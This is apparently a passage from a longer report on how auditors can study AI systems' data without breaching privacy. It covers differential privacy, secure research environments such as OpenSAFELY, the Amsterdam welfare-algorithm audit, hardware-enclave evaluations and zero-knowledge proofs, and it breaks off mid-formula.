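Details left in data after names are removed can still identify people. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, found the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching his birth date, sex and postcode to a list of voters. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each username. Reporters identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches for services in her town and for people with her surname.

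The number AOL gave each user let the reporters read all of one person's searches together. Francis and Dewes (2026) argue in *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* that deleting such numbers would have prevented this attack. But some audits, such as the self-harm study, need a code that links each user's chats.

### Suppressing rare records

A table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of details that an outsider might know, such as age, sex and postcode, appears in at least *k* records. With *k* = 10, someone looking for a neighbour's record finds at least ten candidates. The data holder makes details vaguer, for example by changing 43 to 40–49, and deletes records that still stand out. But if all the candidates have the same diagnosis, the searcher still learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

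Suppression affects small groups most. Suppose a hospital wants to release risk scores for 4,000 White and 40 Black patients. It divides the patients of each ethnicity into eight groups by age and sex, and each group must have at least ten people. The White groups have 500 patients on average and are safe to release. The Black groups have five on average, so the hospital has to merge them, delete many of them or leave out ethnicity. An auditor looking for the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found might have almost nothing left to compare.

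### Adding calibrated noise

The holder of a *k*-anonymous table has to guess what outsiders already know. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids this guess by adding randomness to the published results. A procedure *M* is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every set of possible results *S* and every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records. In words, any published result must be almost as likely without a given person's records as with them. The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be. With ε = 0.5, one person's records can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. The δ term allows a small exception, and is zero in the example below.

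Suppose a developer wants to publish how many users its chatbot told to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. One person can change this count by at most 1. The developer adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a standard deviation of

√2/ε = √2/0.5 ≈ 2.8.

An error of that size matters little if the true count is 12,000, but if it is 12, the published figure will fall between about 6 and 18 in 95% of cases. The noise also grows with the number of questions, because each answer reveals a little more. In the simplest method of accounting, ten questions about the same users split the ε of 0.5, so each answer has an ε of 0.05 and ten times the noise.

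| True count | Typical error, one question | Typical error, ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 120 | 2.4% | 24% |
| 12 | 24% | 236% |

Auditors often face the case in the bottom row. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 affects 12 people in a service with 1.2 million users. If the count rose from 12 to 18 after an update, an auditor could not confidently detect the change from the two published figures, because the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 4. The auditor also cannot read the 12 conversations to find out what went wrong.

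A developer can add less noise by choosing a larger ε, but this weakens the privacy guarantee. The developer also chooses whether the guarantee protects each chat or each person's entire history. One user with 500 chats can change a count of chats by 500, so hiding that user's history takes 500 times as much noise as hiding one chat at the same ε, unless the developer limits how many chats it counts per person. To judge the guarantee, an auditor needs to know both ε and whether it applies to a chat or a person.

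Differential privacy has an advantage over suppression for auditors. If the developer publishes the amount of noise it added, auditors can calculate how far off each figure is likely to be, whereas they usually cannot calculate the error caused by deleting records.

### Generating synthetic data

A developer can also train a statistical model on its real records and use the model to generate artificial records with similar patterns. An artificial record need not correspond to any real person, but a model that has memorised its training data may reproduce someone's record. Training the model with differential privacy limits this risk, but the added noise can again make the data less accurate.

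Synthetic data are most useful for preparing an audit. An auditor can write and test the analysis on synthetic records, then ask the developer to run it on the real ones. Synthetic data are poor evidence of how a system treats people, because they contain only the patterns that the generator learned. If a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in Welsh and the generator did not learn this pattern, the synthetic chats will not show it, and the auditor will have no reason to suspect a fault.

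### Facebook's data on shared links

In 2018 Facebook agreed to give academics data on how its users shared and read web links, so that they could study the effects of social media on elections. Social Science One, an organisation set up by the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily, would choose the researchers. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected to spend two months on the data, but it took twenty.

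King and Persily blame most of the delay on Facebook's reading of the GDPR and of its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Facebook sometimes argued that these prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals, even in de-identified or aggregated form. King and Persily disagreed and thought it would be enough to aggregate the data for each link, vet the researchers and monitor their work, but they accepted differential privacy because Facebook's lawyers would approve it. Facebook (2020) reported spending more than $11 million and assigning over 20 full-time staff.

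The dataset came out in February 2020 and contained over 10 trillion numbers. It covered 38 million links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. Facebook's *Private environment data tables* lists counts of views, clicks, shares and reactions for each link, by country, month, age group and gender, and by political leaning. Age and gender alone give 21 combinations. A link with 2,100 clicks in one country in a month therefore averages only 100 clicks per combination, and Facebook added noise to each count separately.

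Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* says that the noise protects single actions, such as one person's click on one link, and gives a person's whole history only "a degree" of protection. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that the noise can still mislead researchers, because an ordinary analysis of such data can make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reverse its direction. They developed corrections that remove these biases from some common analyses but leave more uncertainty than the original data would. King and Persily compare the result to a large sample instead of all the data, and concede that the protections may make some valid questions about small groups impossible to answer.

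The rule that a link needed 100 public shares caused a separate problem by overrepresenting fake news in the dataset. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the dataset with a representative sample of web users. Fake news accounted for 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the sample but 10% in the dataset. Once viewed, fake stories were more likely than other links to be shared publicly, so they were more likely to pass the threshold. When the researchers applied a similar threshold to the representative sample, the proportion of fake news rose to 7%.

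Part of the remaining gap came from a data error unrelated to privacy. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left out all US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. Dozens of papers had relied on the data by then, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. When Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis on corrected data, the share of fake news fell from 10% to 7%, the same share they had found by applying the threshold to the other sample. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests a mistake rather than an attempt to hide something.

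### The search data Google must share with rivals

A dispute over Google's search logs has produced the most detailed public argument about how to anonymise text that people type. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest digital companies, requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web. Auditors are not among the recipients, and they cannot get the data from those competitors either, who may use it only to improve their search services and may not pass it on.

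Google began offering a dataset of search data in March 2024. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months, and gave figures for a search result only if at least five users had seen it. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, this removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, and rivals showed no meaningful interest in what was left. Francis and Dewes estimate that the dataset left out over 99% of distinct queries but only 42% of total search volume, because people type the common queries so often.

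Francis and Dewes's main objection is that a rare query need not identify anyone. Only one person may ever have typed a particular question about which cereal brands contain genetically modified ingredients, but millions could have. Francis and Dewes propose filtering by word instead, so that a query that combines common words in a new way stays in the data. Dewes works for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google.

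The Commission adopted a similar approach in its decision of 16 July 2026. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid to help design the method and who blogs as Ted, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, sets out the steps:

1. Google removes user identifiers, exact times and other details that could link one person's searches.
2. It deletes any query containing a word, name or number that fewer than 50 people searched for in the past year.
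3. It deletes the longest 5% of queries in each language. In English the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
4. It replaces each user's location with a large region and checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, type of device and language. If not, it gives only the country, and if that is still not enough, it deletes the record.
5. It reconnects up to three successive queries when a user was refining the same search.

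Recipients must pass an independent audit before they receive any data, keep the data in a separate system and delete them after 13 months. They may not try to identify anyone. The protection covers only the person who typed the query. Someone else's name can remain in the data if enough people have searched for it, so the GDPR still applies.

Neither Desfontaines nor Francis and Dewes think differential privacy would work here, because the noise needed for a meaningful guarantee would ruin such varied data. Francis and Dewes point out that the US Census Bureau accepted an ε of about 40 for far simpler data. At that value, including one person's records could in principle make a result e^40 (more than 200 million billion) times as likely.

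Google says the Commission's method is unsafe. One of its scientists wrote that a Google team had re-identified users in under two hours from data treated with the proposed method, PPC Land reports. The team used AI tools to simulate attackers who link the queries to other information, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*. Desfontaines replies that Google tested an earlier version, ignored the contractual safeguards and mostly did not check whether its identifications were correct. He also accepts that some of Google's findings revealed too much risk. The Commission responded by enlarging the regions, raising the minimum group size and removing sponsored results.

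Google's original filter seems hard to defend on privacy grounds, since it deleted vast numbers of harmless queries. But Google's tests led to better protection, and they are a warning to anyone who plans to release text after filtering out rare words. Google challenged the decision in court on 29 September (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026) and asked for its suspension, according to The News International's report *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). There seems to have been no ruling by early December.

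A developer and an auditor could not simply copy this method. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, wrote to the Commission in May that the measures might not be enough to make data anonymous in other cases. Contractual safeguards count towards anonymity here because a binding decision imposes them on Google. No such decision backs a confidentiality agreement that a developer and a university draw up themselves.

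### Why chats are harder to de-identify than tables

Identifying details are harder to remove from chats than from tables. The holder of a table knows which column contains the postcode, but chat users can mention where they live in any sentence, or give it away by complaining about a delayed train. A filter for names and numbers will miss a user who says they are the only midwife on a small island.

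The filters designed for Google's queries would also delete most of a chat log. Few people could describe a medical problem to a chatbot within the 75-character limit. Removing any text that contains a rare word would not work much better. If each word has a 1% chance of being too rare, a five-word query is kept 95% of the time, but a 300-word conversation is kept only 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The developer could delete just the rare words, but these might include the name of the drug the auditor is asking about.

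Language models have made it easier to identify people from data even after names and other identifying details are removed. In early 2026 the computer scientist Tianshi Li tested this on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had conducted using its AI and then published. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works and their authors, and in some cases to one person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous online accounts belonging to the same person. In their best result, the models found 68% of the true matches, and about 90% of the matches they proposed were correct, while the best older method found almost none.

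Scientists and people who post a lot online are easier to find than most chatbot users, so these rates probably overstate the risk for a typical log. But an employer or former partner who already knows a lot about someone may recognise them without searching the web, which is why the protective order covering OpenAI's 20 million ChatGPT logs matters.

A developer could have a language model rewrite each chat in neutral words or reduce it to a few labels, such as "asked about overdose; received helpline number". This hides more about the user, but an auditor cannot judge whether an answer was dangerous without its exact wording, and has to trust that the developer's model described the chat accurately.

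### Checking that the data are complete

An auditor who receives cleaned data also has to check whether anything is missing that should be there. Facebook's error went unnoticed for a year and a half. Feinberg reported in *The Independent* that an outside researcher, Fabio Giglietto, discovered it. Engadget reported that a report on popular content, which Facebook published in August 2021, made the discovery possible. One researcher quoted in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* said they should have demanded more evidence that the data were valid.

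Privacy measures make such errors harder to spot. When a group is missing, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the developer suppressed it to protect people, lost it by accident or left it out on purpose. Noise can hide a small gap altogether. Auditors should ask how many records each step removed, broken down by language, country and age group where the numbers are large enough. They can compare the totals with figures the developer has given to investors or regulators, although those figures also come from the developer.

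Auditors can also create test accounts, hold conversations and check whether those conversations appear in the data. If a developer claims to have supplied every chat but has lost a random 5%, an auditor who planted 100 chats has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the text is still recognisable and the privacy filters would not have removed it. It also detects only gaps that affect the test accounts. The Facebook data left out users with no detectable political leaning, so test accounts that followed politicians' pages would probably all have appeared in it.

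## Secure research environments

Stripping a chat of everything that might identify the user often removes what an auditor needs to read. A secure research environment can leave more detail in place because it controls who sees the data and what they take away. Approved people analyse the records on a computer system run by another organisation or person, and they can keep only the results that the operator's staff have checked. In the UK, these systems are also called trusted research environments, secure data environments or safe havens.

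The GDPR's conditions for sharing personal data still apply inside a secure research environment. The EDPB's draft research guidelines list such an environment among the safeguards controllers may need, so offering to use one strengthens a request for data. Researchers who never see the personal data can still be controllers if they decide why and how someone else analyses it.

### From application to release

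Suppose the team studying self-harm wants to analyse a developer's chat logs in this way. It has to submit a research plan, which whoever controls the data approves or rejects. Each team member takes training and signs an agreement. They then log in to a remote desktop, which shows them the chats while the files stay on the operator's servers. They cannot download anything, and the system records what they do. Before they publish a table, a trained member of staff checks whether it could reveal anything about a particular user.

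Some environments are stricter. One at the University of Tartu that holds Estonian health records has no general internet connection and continuously records each user's screen, according to *Data Resource Profile*.

Many operators assess their controls with a framework called the Five Safes. It began as a description of a data laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics, as the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains.

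| | Question | Usual control | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data lawful, ethical and sensible? | Project approval | Research that serves no good purpose |
| Safe people | Can the users be trusted? | Training, accreditation, signed agreements | Carelessness and deliberate misuse |
| Safe data | Could someone identify a person from the data? | Removing names, using codes | A researcher recognising a neighbour |
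| Safe settings | Does the system limit misuse and mistakes? | Remote login, no downloads, logging | Copying and leaks |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | A check before release | A published table that exposes someone |

According to the Five Safes website, the operator can consider each of the five controls separately but has to judge them together to decide whether access is acceptable. Whole conversations about self-harm rate poorly on "safe data", so the other four controls have to be strict, while weekly totals might need hardly any control.

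The checker has to compare each result with everything already released, as well as look for names, because tables that identify no one separately can reveal information about a person when combined. Suppose one table shows that 12 patients on a ward received a false alarm, and a later table, which leaves out the ward's only patient over 90, shows 11. Together, the tables reveal that the oldest patient received a false alarm.

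### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY is a stricter system for analysing family doctors' records in England, in which researchers never see the records at all. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built it during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Bennett Institute's *The Past, Present and Future of OpenSAFELY* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Researchers write their code on their own computers and test it on dummy data, which are randomly generated records in the same format as the real ones.
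2. They submit the code, and the system runs it automatically in the data centres that already hold the records. A public web page shows who requested each job, what it does and when it ran.
3. The researchers view the resulting tables and graphs in a secure viewer.
4. If they want to take a result out, at least two trained people check that it identifies nobody.

Researchers can keep their code private while they work, but must publish it once they share results. Anyone can then check an auditor's method without access to the records. The institute does not give researchers pseudonymised copies of the records, even inside the secure system, because it considers them too easy to re-identify.

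OpenSAFELY covered 58 million patients' records in 2024 (Clinical Trials Arena, 2024), and analysts at dozens of organisations have used it for over 200 projects (Royal Anniversary Trust, *University of Oxford*). A group that makes up one in 10,000 of those patients has 5,800 members, so auditors can study many groups whose results a single hospital would have to suppress. During the pandemic, analyses in OpenSAFELY found lower vaccination rates among Black communities and people with severe mental illness or learning disabilities (Bennett Institute, *Essential infrastructure*, 2026).

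Until February 2026, researchers could use the service only for questions about Covid-19. NHS England now accepts other applications, decides which to approve and charges £25,000 per project, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). A small campaign group might struggle to pay that.

The Bennett Institute says that the British Medical Association, the Royal College of General Practitioners and medConfidential trust it. All three objected to Foresight, the NHS model trained on patients' histories. Their support for the institute's OpenSAFELY platform suggests that they objected to how the Foresight project used family doctors' records, not to all research on them.

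OpenSAFELY excludes written notes, letters and images, according to *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025), a leaflet for patients. An auditor could use it to compare a risk score with patients' later diagnoses if the records contain the score or the data needed to calculate it. But the auditor could not use it to test software that drafts doctors' notes or reads scans.

Dummy data also contain no real patterns, so researchers can't notice something odd while browsing. The Bennett Institute considers this an advantage, because researchers have to decide what they are testing before they see results. This approach works well for confirming a suspected bias, but it makes faults nobody thought of harder to discover.

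### The Amsterdam welfare audit

In 2025 journalists published an audit of a welfare algorithm. They used a similar method but had no secure environment to log in to. Amsterdam had developed the algorithm, called Smart Check, to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, not including gender or ethnicity. The city sent applications with a score above 0.56 to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

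Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, audited Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. According to Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city handed over code and documentation after Lighthouse made a public records request in January 2023. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real records and returned only totals. Reporters had found Rotterdam's welfare algorithm harder to investigate. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) recounts how officials there sent them key information by accident.

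For each group of applicants, Amsterdam returned the number the model had rightly and wrongly flagged, and the number it had rightly and wrongly passed over. The rates that Lighthouse published for the original model imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly passed over | 261 | 243 |
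| Rightly passed over | 393 | 226 |

These totals are enough to compare definitions of fairness. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch people. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which suggests bias against Dutch people. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

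By that measure, the original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases in training, and the gap nearly disappeared. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, however, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those under the old process. In November the city announced it would shelve the model.

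The journalists could not read individual case files, so they could not check whether applications that the city labeled "investigation worthy" deserved the label. The city admitted that its staff had applied it subjectively. The city returned figures for eight characteristics separately, such as gender and citizenship, so the journalists could not tell whether the model treated non-Dutch women worse than either non-Dutch people or women in general.

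The journalists also had to trust the city's figures. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely matched the city's internal reports. But when the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Some results for the corrected model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were the same.

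In Amsterdam, the city under audit ran the tests itself. OpenSAFELY would have reduced this problem, because it runs submitted code automatically and keeps a public record of each job. The audit also depended on the city's willingness to run the tests, which took both sides a good deal of time. Lighthouse suggests the arrangement as a template for auditing public-sector algorithms. A private developer would have to agree to it or be made to, since journalists usually can't get its code through a public records request.

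### Why AI is harder to fit in

Output checkers are used to reviewing tables and graphs, but a trained model may consist of millions of numbers that a person cannot interpret. If some of those numbers encode memorised records, exporting the model could take personal data out of the environment, as *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* explains.

Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, describe three cases from PIONEER, an NHS environment in Birmingham. Staff found individual patients' data in AI models and reports that researchers had asked to take out, and removed the data before release. File size did not reliably indicate a problem, and the programming tools gave no alert. In one case, finding the data required knowing that this type of model stores some of its training examples.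 Baragilly and colleagues recommend releasing results as plain text where possible and using automated checks to decide which files need an expert's attention. The cases show how leaks can happen but don't measure how often they do.

Another approach is to attack the model before releasing it. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, present free software for this. One of its tests tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Another hides one detail of a record, such as a diagnosis, and measures how often the model's answers reveal it. The test then compares people in the training data with people who were not:

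risk ratio = share of training records revealed / share of other records revealed.

If the test reveals the diagnosis in 2% of the training records and 2% of the other records, the ratio is 1, and the model has probably learned only a general pattern. If it reveals the diagnosis in 6% of the training records and 2% of the others, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the model has retained details about people in its training data.

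Smith and colleagues warn against relying on average results, because a model that is safe for nearly everyone can still expose a few people. Operators also cannot recall a model or prevent attacks on it once it is public, so the software estimates the worst case as well. The software was built around standard models such as decision trees, and testing a large language model this way would take far more computing power.

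Many audits avoid this problem because the auditor brings a finished model into the environment and takes out only error rates. The developer then has to trust the environment's operator with the model's weights, unless special hardware protects them.

**Computing power.** A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is too much for many systems designed to analyse tables. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) concludes that large training runs in secure environments may need special computing clusters or partnerships with large cloud companies. Running an existing model takes less computing power, and the environment in Tartu has the processors to do it. But if the environment has no internet connection, auditors cannot send chats to a commercial model for sorting and need a model they can install inside.

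A checker can require every number in a table to cover at least ten people, but no such rule works for a quotation, so the checker has to guess who might recognise the writer. The self-harm team could read whole conversations inside the environment, label the chatbot's replies as safe or dangerous, and release only the counts. Readers would then have to trust the labels. To help them judge the labels' reliability, a second approved team could label the same sample independently, and the two teams could publish how often they agreed.

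### Who runs the environment

Whoever runs the environment can see what auditors are looking for and may decide which results they can take out. Meta gives researchers access to the Meta Content Library, a collection of posts from its platforms, through either its own Secure Research Environment or the Virtual Data Enclave, which the University of Michigan hosts through its Social Media Archive (SOMAR). According to Meta's *Secure computing platforms*, the lead researcher has to choose one of them for all their work with the library, and computing in Meta's environment is free. For the more independent university enclave, SOMAR has charged new users $1,000 plus $371 a month since March 2026, or $5,452 for the first year.

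Independence from the company matters most when a study might embarrass it. A company that logs every query could learn what an auditor suspects and prepare a reply, or correct the fault before the auditor publishes. If its staff also check results, they could block a damaging one by calling it a privacy risk. There seems to be no public evidence that Meta has done either, but researchers would find it hard to detect. A university has less reason to interfere, but it still depends on the company for the data and may not notice if some are missing.

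Neither of Meta's options helps every auditor. Journalists and independent researchers cannot use the library, according to media researcher Axel Bruns's blog, Snurb.info. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ, calls Meta's approval process arbitrary and criticises the closed systems for preventing researchers from exporting data. The objection about exports is weaker, because preventing them is the main purpose of a secure environment, but it is more persuasive for posts that are already public.

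A public body can have an interest in an audit's result even though it has no product to sell. Amsterdam was testing its own algorithm, and NHS England controls access to Foresight while promoting the model's benefits. An operator independent of both the developer and the organisation using the AI would be better placed to handle a critical audit.

When a national coordinator requires a secure environment under the Digital Services Act, it should ensure that researchers can achieve their aims in it, according to the preamble to the rules published by the Council of the EU. Coordinators could cite this as a reason to reject a company's own environment if it lacked the tools for the study.

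### Proposals for a UK intermediary

The UK is considering an independent body that would manage researchers' access to social media data. The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an expert group set up by the publicly funded Smart Data Research UK, recommended one in September 2026. An interim report in June, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026), had also called for a secure repository of the most urgently needed data and a legal right, similar to the EU's, to request data.

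*Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the taskforce's three recommended routes to data access: clearer guidance on scraping public posts, better ways for users to donate their own data, and an intermediary established by law. The intermediary could accredit researchers and arrange secure access, so researchers would not have to negotiate with each company.

How independent this access would be depends on the design. *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes three types of intermediary. The first would manage access to data that companies still hold. The second would approve requests and require companies to supply the data. The third would provide the data itself and could store it in its own repository. A repository would stop companies from watching auditors' queries, but someone would have to choose in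 advance what to store, so it might lack the data needed to answer an unexpected question.

Boutopoulou (2026), lead author of the taskforce's report, explains in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that a 2025 law already empowers the government to create a system of researcher access, but that it still has to decide how to govern, fund and build the intermediary. The taskforce proposes doing this in stages, and in September a government consultation was still to come. The taskforce's proposals concern social media, so they could help auditors study a recommendation algorithm but might not cover the logs of a stand-alone chatbot.

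## Hardware enclaves and cryptographic proofs

In a secure research environment, both the auditor and the developer have to trust the operator. Hardware enclaves reduce the need for that trust by keeping code and data in a protected area of a processor, hidden even from the machine's operator. Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics instead of special hardware, and let a developer prove a statement about a model or dataset without revealing the model or dataset itself.

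### Why auditors hide their tests

A model trained on the test questions can score higher than its abilities warrant. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

If a developer has published its model's weights, evaluators can run the model on their own computers and keep their test questions secret. Otherwise, they usually send the questions through the developer's interface and rely on the developer's promise not to store them. The developer could give them the weights instead, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret.

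### An enclave audit step by step

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which neither side sees the other's material:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run, what it may output and who receives the result. They can write and test it with a fake model and fake questions.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the program. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
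3. The machine computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. This signed report is called remote attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Each also includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
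5. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
6. The program runs, and the chip encrypts everything it holds in memory with a temporary key.
7. The agreed recipients get the result. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the key.

A hash is useful only if the auditor knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get a file with the same hash. One honest person who does this can then expose an operator that has substituted another program.

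Sometimes the code is secret too, because a developer's method of running its model can be as valuable as the weights. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor then knows, without reading the hidden code, that it cannot leak the questions.

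### Trials from 2024 to 2026

**The OpenMined pilot.** In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used stand-ins for their real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's model, and the institute supplied five rows from a biology dataset. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

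*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion weights, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The tests covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers, with 500 prompts for each. The enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs large models. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

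Those 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU. By these prices, from Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They put the extra cost at 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.

Fitting the model into the enclave also required storing its weights less precisely. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. The enclave can attest that the developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. An auditor testing the compressed model could therefore miss a rare fault that occurs only in the full one.

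**The Gemini trial.** A larger trial followed in 2026, in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI audits, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

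This enclave included an Nvidia H100, a GPU that supports secure enclaves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

| Trial | Model | Test | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of biology data | 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to transfer files and run the test |
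| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama 3.1, compressed | Three tests of 500 prompts | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
| Gemini trial, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's private prompts | Not published |

Trask and colleagues don't publish the model's scores or the cost of running the Gemini tests. They say the enclave slows computing by less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs, which is consistent with the 2024 pilot taking 28 minutes to run a tiny test.

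The trial also fell short of the full procedure. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect or restrict all of that code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators therefore had to trust the company they were testing more than intended.

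The trial also doesn't show that the method works for the largest models. Its GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion weights needs 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That would take at least 25 such chips, and the connections between them would need protection too. Trask and colleagues plan to try this next. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined to run AI evaluations on the same software and wants to use the results to develop voluntary standards.

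### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on a chip manufacturer. Suppose a developer claims that its secret model gets a score *v* on a set of questions *S*. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights *θ*, which works like a sealed envelope: it hides the weights, but the developer cannot change them later without anyone noticing. It then proves that the weights in the envelope satisfy

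*v* = *L*(*f*_θ(*S*)),

where *f*_θ(*S*) is the model's output on the questions and *L* is the scoring rule. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, while one that lies about the score has a negligible chance of passing. The auditor learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the weights.

To make the proof, the developer's software turns each step of the calculation into equations between polynomials over whole numbers, which wrap round at a large prime *p*. The auditor checks the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* of the *p* possible points, so a false equation passes one check with a probability of at most

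*d*/*p*.

If *d* is a million and *p* is a billion billion, that is one in a trillion. The auditor can therefore check the work without repeating it, and additional random numbers hide the developer's values.

### The first audits and their costs

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) used this method to prove how a developer had trained a model. In their system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to each training example and to the finished weights, then proves that training on those examples produced those weights. The developer can then answer an auditor's questions about the examples or the weights, with a proof for each answer.

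One audit checked whether a copyright holder's picture resembled any of the 1,020 flower photographs used to train an image classifier. It cost $108, or about 11 cents per photograph. At that rate, checking a billion images would cost more than $100 million.

Another audit asked whether a film recommendation system had ranked a film lower than it should. ZkAudit compared the film with a random sample of others. To estimate its rank to within a margin ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, a standard formula requires

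*N* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

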